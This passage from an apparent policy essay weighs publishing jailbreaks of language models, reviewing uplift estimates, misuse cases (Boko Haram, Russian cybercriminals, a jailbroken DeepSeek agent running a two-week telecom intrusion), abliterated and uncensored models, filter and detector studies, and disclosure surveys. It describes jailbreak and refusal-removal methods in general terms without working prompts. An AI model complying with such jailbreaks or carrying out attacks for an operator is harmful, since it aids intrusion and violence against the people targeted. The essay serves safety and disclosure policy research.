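The estimate of a few hours comes from the DeepSeek-V4-Pro test. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine estimated that reusing a public jailbreak takes about 15 minutes, compared with 45 and 150 minutes for two attacks that an attacker would have to develop. By those estimates, publication saved between 30 minutes and two and a quarter hours. However, the estimates came from professional researchers. A beginner might need days to find a working attack, or might give up, so publication could determine whether a beginner succeeds.

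Some hosted models are much harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Publishing a universal jailbreak for either model would save an attacker far more money than publishing one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only until the developer updated its classifiers.

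The third and fourth rows of the table matter most for a decision about publishing, but they have the least evidence. In these studies, researchers played the attacker and tested models. None of the studies gave a jailbreak to people with different levels of skill and observed what they could do with it. None compared a new jailbreak with the services that already sell access to models without safeguards, which might be the obvious choice for someone with no technical skill and a little money.

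Researchers could run such an experiment fairly safely by using the method from research on the jailbreak tax. They would train a large open-weight model to refuse questions on some harmless subject and recruit participants ranging from beginners to engineers. Everyone would have the web and a smaller model with no refusals, and randomly chosen participants would also get a paper, a set of working prompts or a packaged tool. Comparing how many questions each group answered correctly, and how quickly, would directly measure uplift. It would also show whether leaving the prompts out of a paper keeps beginners from using it now that they can ask another AI model to fill in the missing parts.

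## Observed misuse and modified models in circulation

Nobody has run that experiment, so the nearest substitute is evidence of what attackers have used in practice. Several reports from 2026 describe people misusing jailbroken models, most of them hosted. The jailbreaks seem to have come from instructors, forum posts and the attackers' own experiments, rather than from research papers.

### Boko Haram

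In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of how Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, uses AI, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said that both of the group's main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to improve explosives, identify captured weapons, and plan and review attacks. Special units managed accounts and paid subscriptions, and switched accounts when a provider blocked one. These details suggest that the group used hosted services, even though Meta and DeepSeek have also released weights.

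Foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, taught selected commanders to jailbreak the chatbots. They brought laptops to the camps and helped later when a chatbot refused a request. It is unclear where the operatives had learned the techniques. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Islamic State has offered such training since 2023, when jailbreak prompts were already circulating on social media. The operatives may well have relied on public material, but they did not necessarily need research papers.

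Juelich did not measure how much AI helped, or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so their accounts of later training are presumably second-hand, and the evidence is too old to show much about current safeguards.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the study as a reason to give researchers a safe way to report jailbreaks. The study supports that proposal reasonably well, because the developers of hosted chatbots could have fixed whatever the instructors were teaching. It supports withholding papers less strongly, because the commanders learned from people they trusted.

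### Russian-speaking cybercriminals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention Russian cybercriminals, and two reports from security companies describe such cases. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes the activity of someone called Trim on a Russian-language crime forum. On March 13, 2026, Trim posted a tutorial with six ways to jailbreak Claude Opus, though *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the date as March 31. On June 21, he returned with an automated tool that looks for weaknesses in websites.

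The tool relied mainly on hosted Claude and used the open-weight model GLM-5 to write the reports. Trim's tutorial recommended open-weight models for requests that Claude still refused. One was a copy of GLM-5 with its refusals removed, running on a server that anyone could rent for $3 an hour. He evidently thought jailbreaking Claude was worth the extra effort even though these models were available.

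In a sense, this misuse depended on a publication, a tutorial written by a criminal. Trim also said that he had adapted a leaked set of the hidden instructions that Anthropic gives Fable 5. If so, no rule about research papers would have prevented that leak. Much of this comes from Trim's advertising, and Maor doesn't describe any attack that a customer carried out with the tool.

The other case is better documented because the attacker accidentally exposed his files. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who posed as an American veteran on a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers. He used a jailbroken Gemini to write posts, manage servers and guess passwords. He broke into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company, and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet. His jailbreak, which he seems to have improvised, combined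 a false claim about his job with an instruction not to refuse, both stored in Gemini's memory across sessions. Trend Micro calls the result an "abliterated" Gemini, but that word normally refers to altering a model's weights, and he had no access to Gemini's weights.

### Attacks with open-weight models

On November 8, 2026, the security researchers Malbear Labs reported an attack on a European telecom company and 13 organizations that used its servers. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that someone writing in Chinese left the work to an agent based on the model DeepSeek Flash and occasionally sent it messages such as "Go on." The jailbreak prompt was about 78,000 characters long, and the transcripts contain no refusals. The operator may have run a private copy of the model or used a hosted one.

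The operator probably assembled such a long prompt for this purpose, perhaps partly from public material. The attack depended more clearly on published information about software flaws. The agent entered through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, then exploited two others, one on the public CVE list since 2020 and the other since 2013.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek to choose targets and start attacks. The attacker caused the confirmed damage by exploiting flaws by hand. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* adds that the attacker tested four other Chinese model families and barely used two Western tools. Such a person may not need a published jailbreak, because they can look for a model that helps when asked directly.

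Some criminals pay for ordinary AI models sold as "hacker AI." Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, reports on leaked source code from one such service. The security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University found that the service used an ordinary open-weight Mistral model with a prompt telling it to act like an AI without restrictions. Its answers mostly paraphrased public articles about security. More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid.

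Early in 2026, criminals who ran their own models were often disappointed too. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that many forum users wanted a private model because nobody could ban them from it. But one seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive," and most users kept returning to commercial ones. Forum users also told newcomers that easy public jailbreaks for Claude had disappeared, partly because providers close the accounts people use to develop new jailbreaks. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that several criminal groups used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for weeks at a time. The two DeepSeek cases became public later in the year, so criminals' preference for hosted models may be weakening.

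Reported cases probably understate the use of open-weight models, because a careful attacker with a private copy might never appear in a report. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company detected and stopped over six months. It could do so because the attackers were using its servers. Malbear, by contrast, found the telecom attack because the operator had left a folder open to the internet, and Unit 42's attacker made much the same mistake.

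### How many modified models there are

The supply of modified models is easier to observe than their use, because people upload them to public hubs. The most detailed count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, looked through the uploads of 15 prolific producers, and used GPT-5 to classify the 17,727 candidates. It found that people had uploaded 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and often run on home computers, between January 2024 and early March 2026. No human checked the classifications, and the same weights can appear more than once because 10a Labs counted uploads.

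In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a different method and arrived at 11,598 models without safeguards. They mapped how models on Hugging Face derive from one another and from training datasets, then trained a program on about 1,200 known examples to infer which other models lacked safeguards. The 84 models they tested answered 69% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. Their total includes models that never had safeguards, so the number of models that had them removed is lower.

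Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put the number of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is one method of removing refusals. The rate 10a Labs measured implies only about 4,400 original models by then across all such methods, so the 6,000 probably includes many copies.

Download figures need even more careful interpretation. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but fewer than 8% of the models had more than 10,000. Twenty-five models had more than a million each, and the ten most popular account for nearly half of all the downloads. The most downloaded, with almost 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer released without safeguards. Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found a similar concentration among providers,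 with the top 20 accounting for nearly 86% of downloads. Download counts can also exceed the number of users, since one automated system can fetch the same file many times.

These figures don't measure how soon a modified version appears after a model's release. But one producer in the 10a Labs data modified models from 72 families in 79 days, so a popular new model of manageable size probably doesn't stay unmodified for long. About 41% of the uploads have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. Modified versions are therefore most plentiful for small models, where a published jailbreak already adds the least.

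### What the hubs' rules achieve

Lin and colleagues say that uploading these models violates Hugging Face's content policy, but that the company acts only when a user complains. Hugging Face had flagged 1,916 of the 11,598 models (16.5%) as not suitable for all audiences, which warns visitors but leaves the models on the site. Moderation also looks weak for image generators. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an investigation of sexual images made without consent, found evidence of safeguards in only 3% of the Hugging Face apps it audited.

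Removing a model from a hub doesn't remove the copies. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models had spread to five other platforms. After 10a Labs finished collecting data, an account that had uploaded 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of the account's models are still in circulation. Removal can still be worthwhile because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, so a hub could make new models noticeably less convenient to run by acting against very few accounts.

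### From research paper to packaged tool

The spread of abliteration is the clearest known example of a research finding that became a tool anyone could use. In June 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a model's refusals depend largely on a single pattern in its internal activity, and that suppressing this pattern stops most of them. Their paper was a study of how models work, and it was as much about modifying weights as about jailbreaks. Hobbyists soon wrote scripts that applied the finding. By about March 2025, Lin and colleagues could identify 548 models made this way, and the models' makers cited six different public scripts.

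Using those scripts still took some understanding of a model's internals. In November 2025 a programmer released a free tool that reduced the work to a single command. The table compares original modified models, excluding compressed copies, before and after the tool's release. It assumes the tool's share throughout the later period was 54%, the figure 10a Labs gives for early 2026.

| | 22 months before the tool | 4.5 months after |
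|---|---|---|
| New models per month | about 89 | about 338 |
| Made with the tool | none | about 180 |
| Made in other ways | about 89 | about 155 |

Monthly output nearly quadrupled, and the number of people who had published at least one such model rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. The tool can't explain all of this growth, because output by other methods also rose by about three quarters. Some of the models counted under other methods may have been made with the tool, since 21% of all the originals have no information about how they were made. Any growth during the earlier period is also not visible in the average of 89, so the increase in November may have been smaller than these figures suggest.

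The current method of removing refusals clearly depended on the paper, but people were removing them before 2024 by retraining models on data without refusals. By Lin and colleagues' broad definition, new models without safeguards were already appearing at a rate of 42 a month in April 2023. The paper led to a cheaper method, which somebody else might have found later. The large increase came 17 months after the paper, when the method became a packaged tool. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's point about ready-made code, but an author's restraint has limits because withholding code would not have stopped other people from writing their own.

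### What people do with modified models

More modified models did not clearly lead to more use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended a model without refusals. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. But the growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the one-command tool came out. 10a Labs links the growth to Ollama, a program that makes models easy to install and run. Nearly a third of the applications used a single model family, Dolphin, mainly because it was available in Ollama's standard library.

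GPT-5 classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Most had a small audience, with an average of seven "stars," GitHub's version of a like. Among Lin and colleagues' 11,598 models, 3,446 had descriptions advertising erotic role-play and 413 had descriptions advertising offensive cybersecurity, which suggests that sex is a much more common interest than crime. Security professionals have lawful uses for the cybersecurity models, and novelists, doctors and researchers may also want a model that doesn't refuse. Researchers can't tell from a description what a particular user does with a model, and the user's prompts stay on a private machine.

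People who can't run a model themselves can rent one from the company Venice.ai, which sells access to a model without refusals for 20 cents per million tokens of input, or roughly 750,000 words. It also commissioned a modified Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, which reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Even without a published jailbreak, many unskilled misusers may therefore be more likely to have access to a model that rarely refuses than their lack of hardware suggests. But a 24-billion-parameter model is far less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so renting one only partly substitutes for a jailbreak of the largest models.

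## Evidence that publication improves defences

Publishing a jailbreak can protect people if it leads a developer to train a more resistant successor, deployers to add better filters, researchers to invent stronger defenses for the weights of future models, or buyers and governments to choose safer models. These uses require different amounts of detail about the jailbreak. Publication does not remove access for anyone who rents or downloads a model without refusals.

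### Training the successor model

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can add examples of it to the refusal training for its next model. But in May 2026 Struppek and colleagues reported that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

DeepSeek may have missed the jailbreak, ignored it, or tried to train it away and failed. V4-Pro refused every harmful request that the testers made in plain words, so the company hadn't neglected refusals altogether. Failure seems the least likely of the three, because a developer can easily check before release whether one fixed prompt still works.

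When a developer doesn't respond, publication achieves nothing by this route and the harm lasts longer, so T in the illustrative formula covers the life of two models instead of one. A researcher who plans to withhold details until the successor comes out should therefore check whether the developer fixed earlier jailbreaks. If it didn't, waiting may only delay the warning to deployers.

Private reports can also go unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, with evidence of extremely harmful answers. He received only an automated reply.

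Two other Chinese developers did change their approach from one model to the next, though it is unclear how much outside findings influenced them. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government testing body, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which reports that the open-weight model's safeguards allowed help with developing software exploits. Four weeks later the model's developer, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A commentator quoted by the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai attributed the delay to the new model's skill at hacking, so it might have held back the weights even without CAISI's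 evaluation.

Moonshot responded more slowly, if it was responding at all. TechInformed reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights despite the government testers' findings about the model's safeguards. Moonshot reduced offensive cyber abilities only in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI could still bypass that model's refusals.

Older jailbreaks performed poorly in the MLCommons test, which suggests that some developers train against published techniques, although newer models may resist them for other reasons. Having the exact prompts helps a developer train a model against a technique and check whether the training worked. But nobody else needs the prompts for this purpose, and a researcher can send them privately.

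### Filters that deployers add

A filter is quicker to update than a model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter can block a whole class of jailbreaks after its makers have seen only a few examples. They used six kinds of jailbreak against three models, two of them open-weight, each with a filter that checked the user's message. For each kind, they took one successful prompt, had another AI model write up to 1,000 similar ones, and retrained the filter on these and ordinary messages.

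The best version of this method cut the success rate of new prompts of the same kinds more than 240-fold. It cut the rate more than 15-fold for modified versions of the jailbreaks, which imitated attackers trying to get around the update. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% when the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% when they added the generated prompts. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless messages than before.

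A 15-fold reduction protects less against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time without the filter and about 3.3% of the time with it. If an attacker tries ten variations, each with an independent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.033)^10, or about 29%. That is still far lower than the near certainty without a filter, and a provider can close the account after several blocked attempts. But as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, rapid updates are inadequate where a single answer could cause great harm.

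Filters also go out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary queries from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks came from public collections, including a website where users voted for the ones that worked. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later.

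Piet and colleagues then let a detector label each week's new messages itself and retrained it on those labels. With the detector set to flag one harmless message in a thousand, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. The method needed human labels only for the first month. The result probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or write prompts to evade it. The method also fails when a completely new kind of jailbreak appears, since the detector doesn't recognize it.

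Both experiments relied on operational detail, but a deployer's need for published prompts depends on its size. A large inference provider sees new jailbreaks in its own traffic and can retrain on them. A small company with a few hundred customers may not see a jailbreak until one succeeds. It is also unlikely to train its own filter, so it mostly needs a supplier that has the prompts.

A description of a class of jailbreak is sometimes enough for developers to start work on a defence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes detectors that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini models. Google's engineers specifically wanted the detectors to withstand a class of jailbreak that researchers at Anthropic had described in 2024. Anthropic's publication thus gave them a target, though they might well have found the problem themselves. Developers can train a filter from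 written rules without using any jailbreaks, as with Anthropic's revised biology classifier, but such a filter may miss a request that disguises its subject.

None of these studies compared a filter trained from a general description with one trained from working prompts. AI models can now write plausible examples from a description, so the advantage of having real prompts may be smaller than it was in 2024.

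### Defenses inside the weights

A deployer's filter has no effect on private copies of a model, so researchers have looked for defenses that survive changes to the weights, but most have failed. Tampering defeated the specially defended models that Hossain and colleagues tested, and earlier methods usually failed within several hundred steps of hostile retraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. They focused on biology that could be relevant to weapons and used an AI model to compile a list of key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. In the stricter version, they removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8% to 9% of the total. In a milder version, they used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.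 They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text.

The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the chosen subjects and scored as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text like what they had removed. The models still resisted relearning the material, which made filtering more than ten times as durable as earlier defenses. Retraining on harmless text didn't weaken filtering either, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

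A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two defenses complement each other. But none of the defenses withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. The retraining runs took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a rich attacker could retrain a model for much longer. The tests used exam questions and fairly small models, so it is unclear how well filtering would limit a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

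Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work when developers remove an entire scientific field, but not for simpler tendencies such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests. They also note that OpenAI found one version of it ineffective for gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders share so much knowledge that filtering out what one side uses without affecting the other may be impossible.

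Jailbreak prompts contributed nothing to this defense, since its designers worked from documents about biology, but publications about weight modification helped in testing it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their attacks, including the number of steps and examples, with those in ten earlier papers, and ran longer attacks than those papers had. Without those details, they would have found it harder to tell whether their models were more durable. This is a fair argument for publishing the settings of an attack on a defense, though such settings can also save an attacker some work. It doesn't apply to publishing another prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question.

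### Attackers who adapt and tests that developers can learn

A defense that stops every known jailbreak may still be weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing most of those defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a similar study by Zhan and colleagues, who got past each of the eight defenses they tested more than half the time. Those eight, and several of the 12, protect against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model, but jailbreak defenses face much the same difficulty.

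Three of the 12 defenses involved training models on known attacks, which is how a developer would normally use a published jailbreak. Their failure suggests that this training can stop those attacks without removing the underlying weakness. It also fits the earlier finding that retraining may just move the weakness.

The 90% figure describes attackers with plenty of skill and computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defense could be broken, and deliberately didn't study how hard it was. Someone who pastes a prompt from a paper into a bank's chatbot doesn't adapt it, so a filter that fails against experts may still stop that person. Even a brittle filter can therefore offset part of the harm from publication, if the deployer installs it before the prompts come out.

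Public prompts also make poor tests once developers have trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares how filters handled 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that the researchers wrote. Every filter did worse on the new prompts. Even Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Memorization may explain some of the gap, but the new prompts were also subtler. They put the request in a context that a filter had to understand, whereas the public prompts tended to be openly harmful.

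*GuardNet* (2026) gives a more extreme example. One widely used detector scored a perfect 1.0 on a test that overlapped with public data, and zero on a set of 200 unfamiliar prompts. The problem is probably smaller than the zero suggests, because the detector's makers designed it to find prompt injections and the second set consists largely of plainly worded requests, which may fall outside its intended use. Even so, a deployer who had seen only the first score would have badly overestimated what the detector could do.

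These results weaken the case for publishing large collections of working prompts to improve defences, because a developer can use the prompts to raise its scores without making its model much harder to break. They also strengthen the case for reporting that defences fail. Without such reports, deployers would still trust the near-zero attack success rates, and they can act on the reports without seeing any attacks.

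### Better choices by buyers and governments

Several organizations now publish the comparisons of jailbreak resistance that buyers need. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran the downloaded weights themselves instead of using the companies' services. The American models in the evaluation included the open-weight gpt-oss, so buyers who wanted open weights had an alternative to consider.

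CAISI isn't neutral. The White House had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But other testers had already reached a similar view of DeepSeek. In February 2025, Fortune reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1 and found serious weaknesses.

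The warnings didn't noticeably deter people from downloading DeepSeek models. By CAISI's own figures, downloads grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and the February report was public for most of that time. Downloads might have grown even faster without the report. Many people may also have wanted the models for uses where a jailbreak hardly matters, such as summarizing their own documents.

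Some customers want a model that refuses less. Fireworks AI, which sells access to DeepSeek V4 Pro, advertises in *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* that the August 2026 version of the model refused none of 840 security tasks and solved them at half the cost of the highest-scoring model in the test. Its customers may be honest security teams who are tired of having legitimate requests refused, but demand for fewer refusals gives a developer little reason to respond to a jailbreak report.

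Buyers who do care about resistance have to know which tests to believe. In May 2026, FAR.AI's testers jailbroke DeepSeek V4 Pro almost every time, using attacks they had chosen for the purpose. Two months later, the cloud company Ubicloud tested it with published attacks and gave it 93.5 out of 100 for jailbreak resistance. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100, so a buyer who saw only Ubicloud's scores could reasonably conclude that V4 Pro was only a little weaker than the best models.

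CAISI's method for GLM-5.2 deals with part of this problem. Its staff wrote 30 malicious requests about hacking, tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model, and reported the result for whichever jailbreak worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten exploit-development tasks that had no openly malicious purpose.

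Those two findings may explain why criminals had a different impression. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak for hacking. They may have had better jailbreaks than the 30 in the test, or found that leaving out any mention of a crime was enough. CAISI tested misuse only through prompts, not through copies of the model with refusals removed.

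*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks four hosted models by the cost of jailbreaking them reliably, a measure that can be easier to interpret than a percentage. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. The two strongest models withstood attacks costing up to an estimated $14,000, so the weakest must have cost less than about $140 to jailbreak. Testers could rank open-weight models the same way for deployers who plan to put them behind a chat window.

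Governments can use such results when they buy AI. NIST says that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, to support evaluations during procurement. A large customer could require a minimum resistance to jailbreaks, which might persuade a developer to strengthen its model's defences even if a research paper had not. There is no evidence yet that this has happened with an open-weight model.

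A buyer needs only the results, the general types of attack used and enough detail about the method to judge whether the test was fair. The testers need working prompts, but they can keep them private or let an auditor check them.

### Would secrecy leave defenders blind?

Supporters of publication reply that attackers will find the same jailbreaks anyway, so secrecy would only keep defenders from learning about them. The claim about attackers is plausible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research in which one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. An attacker needs only one, so less experienced criminals could succeed even though they would presumably find fewer.

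When a jailbreak is easy to rediscover, publishing it does less harm because attackers are more likely to have it anyway. The published prompt is also less useful to defenders. If a model has a hundred similar jailbreaks, blocking the published one leaves 99, so a deployer benefits more from learning what class they belong to. Defenders can also run the same searches as attackers. Rediscovery is easy partly because the techniques that attackers combine were themselves published.

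The second half of the reply assumes that defenders can learn about jailbreaks only from public sources. The table shows what each defence's developers used, and who would have needed the working prompts.

| Defense | Jailbreak material used | Who needs working prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter retrained from a few examples (Peng and colleagues) | One successful prompt of each kind | Whoever trains the filter |
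| Detector updated weekly (Piet and colleagues) | Public collections, to imitate a provider's traffic | Whoever trains the detector |
| Detectors for Gemini | A published class of attack | The developer, for testing |
| Filtered training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | None | Nobody |
| Government comparison of models (CAISI) | 30 public jailbreaks | The testers |

In each case where somebody needed the prompts, a researcher could in principle have shared them privately with a fairly small group. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks. But a filter for DeepSeek or Kimi is most useful to the inference providers and deployers that run those models, and an agreement among developers doesn't automatically include them.

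A filter supplier could reach small deployers by distributing a retrained filter without disclosing the prompts used to train it. Attackers could download the filter too and practice against it on their own machines, so it would need regular updates. Beating it would still take more effort than pasting a copied prompt. Suppliers would first have to get the prompts from researchers. Small deployers would also have to know that they needed the update, which is a reason to announce the general class of the flaw publicly even when the prompts stay private.

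Independent researchers would lose more from secrecy than companies would. Piet and colleagues had no traffic from a popular chatbot of their own to study, so without public collections of jailbreaks they couldn't have measured how quickly detectors go out of date. But jailbreaks from 2023 were recent enough for their study in 2025. For an open-weight model, a similar delay in publishing jailbreaks would cover much of the time that honest deployers use it, and researchers would still get the prompts eventually.

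## What researchers disclose and withhold

Researchers could provide many of these benefits by sending their prompts privately to the people who train models and filters, but judging by their papers, few do.

### Eighty papers on language model security

Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for the word "security" together with terms for three kinds of attack: altering an input so that the model makes a mistake (adversarial), planting a hidden trigger in the model (backdoor), and recovering private text from the model (data reconstruction). They left "attack" and "defense" out of the search to avoid skewing the results, and used titles and abstracts to discard irrelevant papers.

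To check the sample's coverage, they ran a separate citation search, which found about 200 security papers at the field's main conferences and journals. The sample included seventy of these, roughly a third. It covers jailbreaks less well, because "jailbreak" was not a search term and the survey excludes papers posted online without peer review, as much of the research on attacks is.

None of the 80 papers declared coordinated disclosure. Lent and colleagues looked in the sections where authors would normally mention it, then searched the rest of the text for words such as "disclose," "contact" and "company."

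The choice of models makes this result less surprising. Some authors attacked simple models that they had trained themselves, so they had nobody else to tell. Many others attacked BERT and RoBERTa, older open models from Google and Meta that are now far from the state of the art, and they may reasonably have doubted that the companies would fix another flaw. Lent and colleagues answer that people still use both models heavily and that the companies still offer official versions, so the authors could have written to them. Authors who attacked newer hosted models, including OpenAI's, also didn't state whether they had told the company, even though they couldn't use the model's age as an excuse.

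The survey records only what authors wrote, so it may have missed some who emailed a company and didn't mention it, though disclosure reflects well on a researcher and takes one sentence to report. Lent and colleagues also cite a case from outside the sample. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI about a way to steal part of a hosted model, and they published after the company had reduced the risk.

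About half of the papers (41 of 80) did not discuss ethics at all. Misuse was the harm that authors mentioned most often, but only 37% mentioned it. Authors also disagreed about which work is risky. One team considered its defense impossible to misuse, while another warned that attackers could study its defense to get around it. The warning looks more realistic, given how easily Nasr and colleagues beat published defenses by adapting their attacks.

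Lent and colleagues also found that 36% of the papers had no usable public code, because the authors hadn't released any, the link was broken or the repository was empty. They consider this a failing because, they argue, attackers will make time to rebuild an attack from a paper but defenders are too busy. That is a good argument when defenders need the attack to test their own systems. It is weaker for jailbreaks of open-weight models, because ready-made code helps the least skilled attackers most and nobody can fix the copies they use. The 36% figure isn't evidence of caution, though, because it includes papers with broken links as well as those whose authors withheld code on purpose.

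### Fifty-four papers on AI agents that hack

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) reviewed 54 papers that are closer to the misuse described earlier. Each paper's main contribution is an AI agent that attacks computer systems, for example by breaking into a server or gaining higher privileges on it. Using searches from June 2026, they found 35 in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and another 19 by following citations of two early papers. They scored each paper on eleven points, had two AI models score the same papers, and reviewed every disagreement.

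Nine of the 54 papers described bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned reporting the bypass to the model's provider. In three others, the researchers chose a model with weaker safeguards instead of bypassing stronger ones.

If a quarter of all researchers in this position reported their bypasses, a sample of only nine papers would still have a 7.5% chance (0.75^9) of turning up no reports. So the result is good evidence that reporting is uncommon, but not that it never happens.

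Other papers in the review suggest that these researchers knew how to report a problem. The only team to find new flaws in ordinary software told the vendors. Three teams told AI companies about dangerous capabilities they had seen during testing, but not about bypasses. Happe and Cito conclude that researchers regard a bypass as a byproduct, something needed to get the experiment running. They trace this habit to the two early papers, one of which was their own.

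Open-weight models could make such reports even rarer. A researcher who downloads a model that doesn't refuse requests has no refusals to bypass, and so finds no jailbreak to report. If more researchers work this way, providers will hear less about weaknesses in their safeguards, even if researchers are as conscientious as before.

The papers also varied in what they released:

| What the authors did | Papers |
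|---|---|
| Published the agent's source code | 21 |
| Published offensive prompts but not the code | 6 |
| Withheld the code or restricted access, citing security | 4 |
| Didn't mention availability | 23 |

Of the 54 teams, 27 published code or prompts that an attacker could use directly. Of those 27, 19 acknowledged that criminals could misuse their work, compared with 12 of the 27 that published neither. In total, 31 teams acknowledged the risk, but only eight took a concrete step against it, such as restricting access or explaining how to defend against AI attackers in particular. Nearly all (49) described how they had kept the agent from causing damage during their own experiments.

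Most of the 23 silent teams may have had no security reason for withholding their code. Academics often don't release code because tidying it is tedious or because they want to use it for their next paper.

Lent and colleagues' survey counts missing code as a shortcoming, while Happe and Cito's counts published code as a tool that any attacker can get. Each view is reasonable for the papers that survey examined. A script that makes BERT misread a film review is of little use to a criminal, but a criminal could reuse an agent that breaks into servers just by giving it a new target. A program that produces working jailbreaks is more like the agent than the script.

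### Advice for a model that nobody will patch

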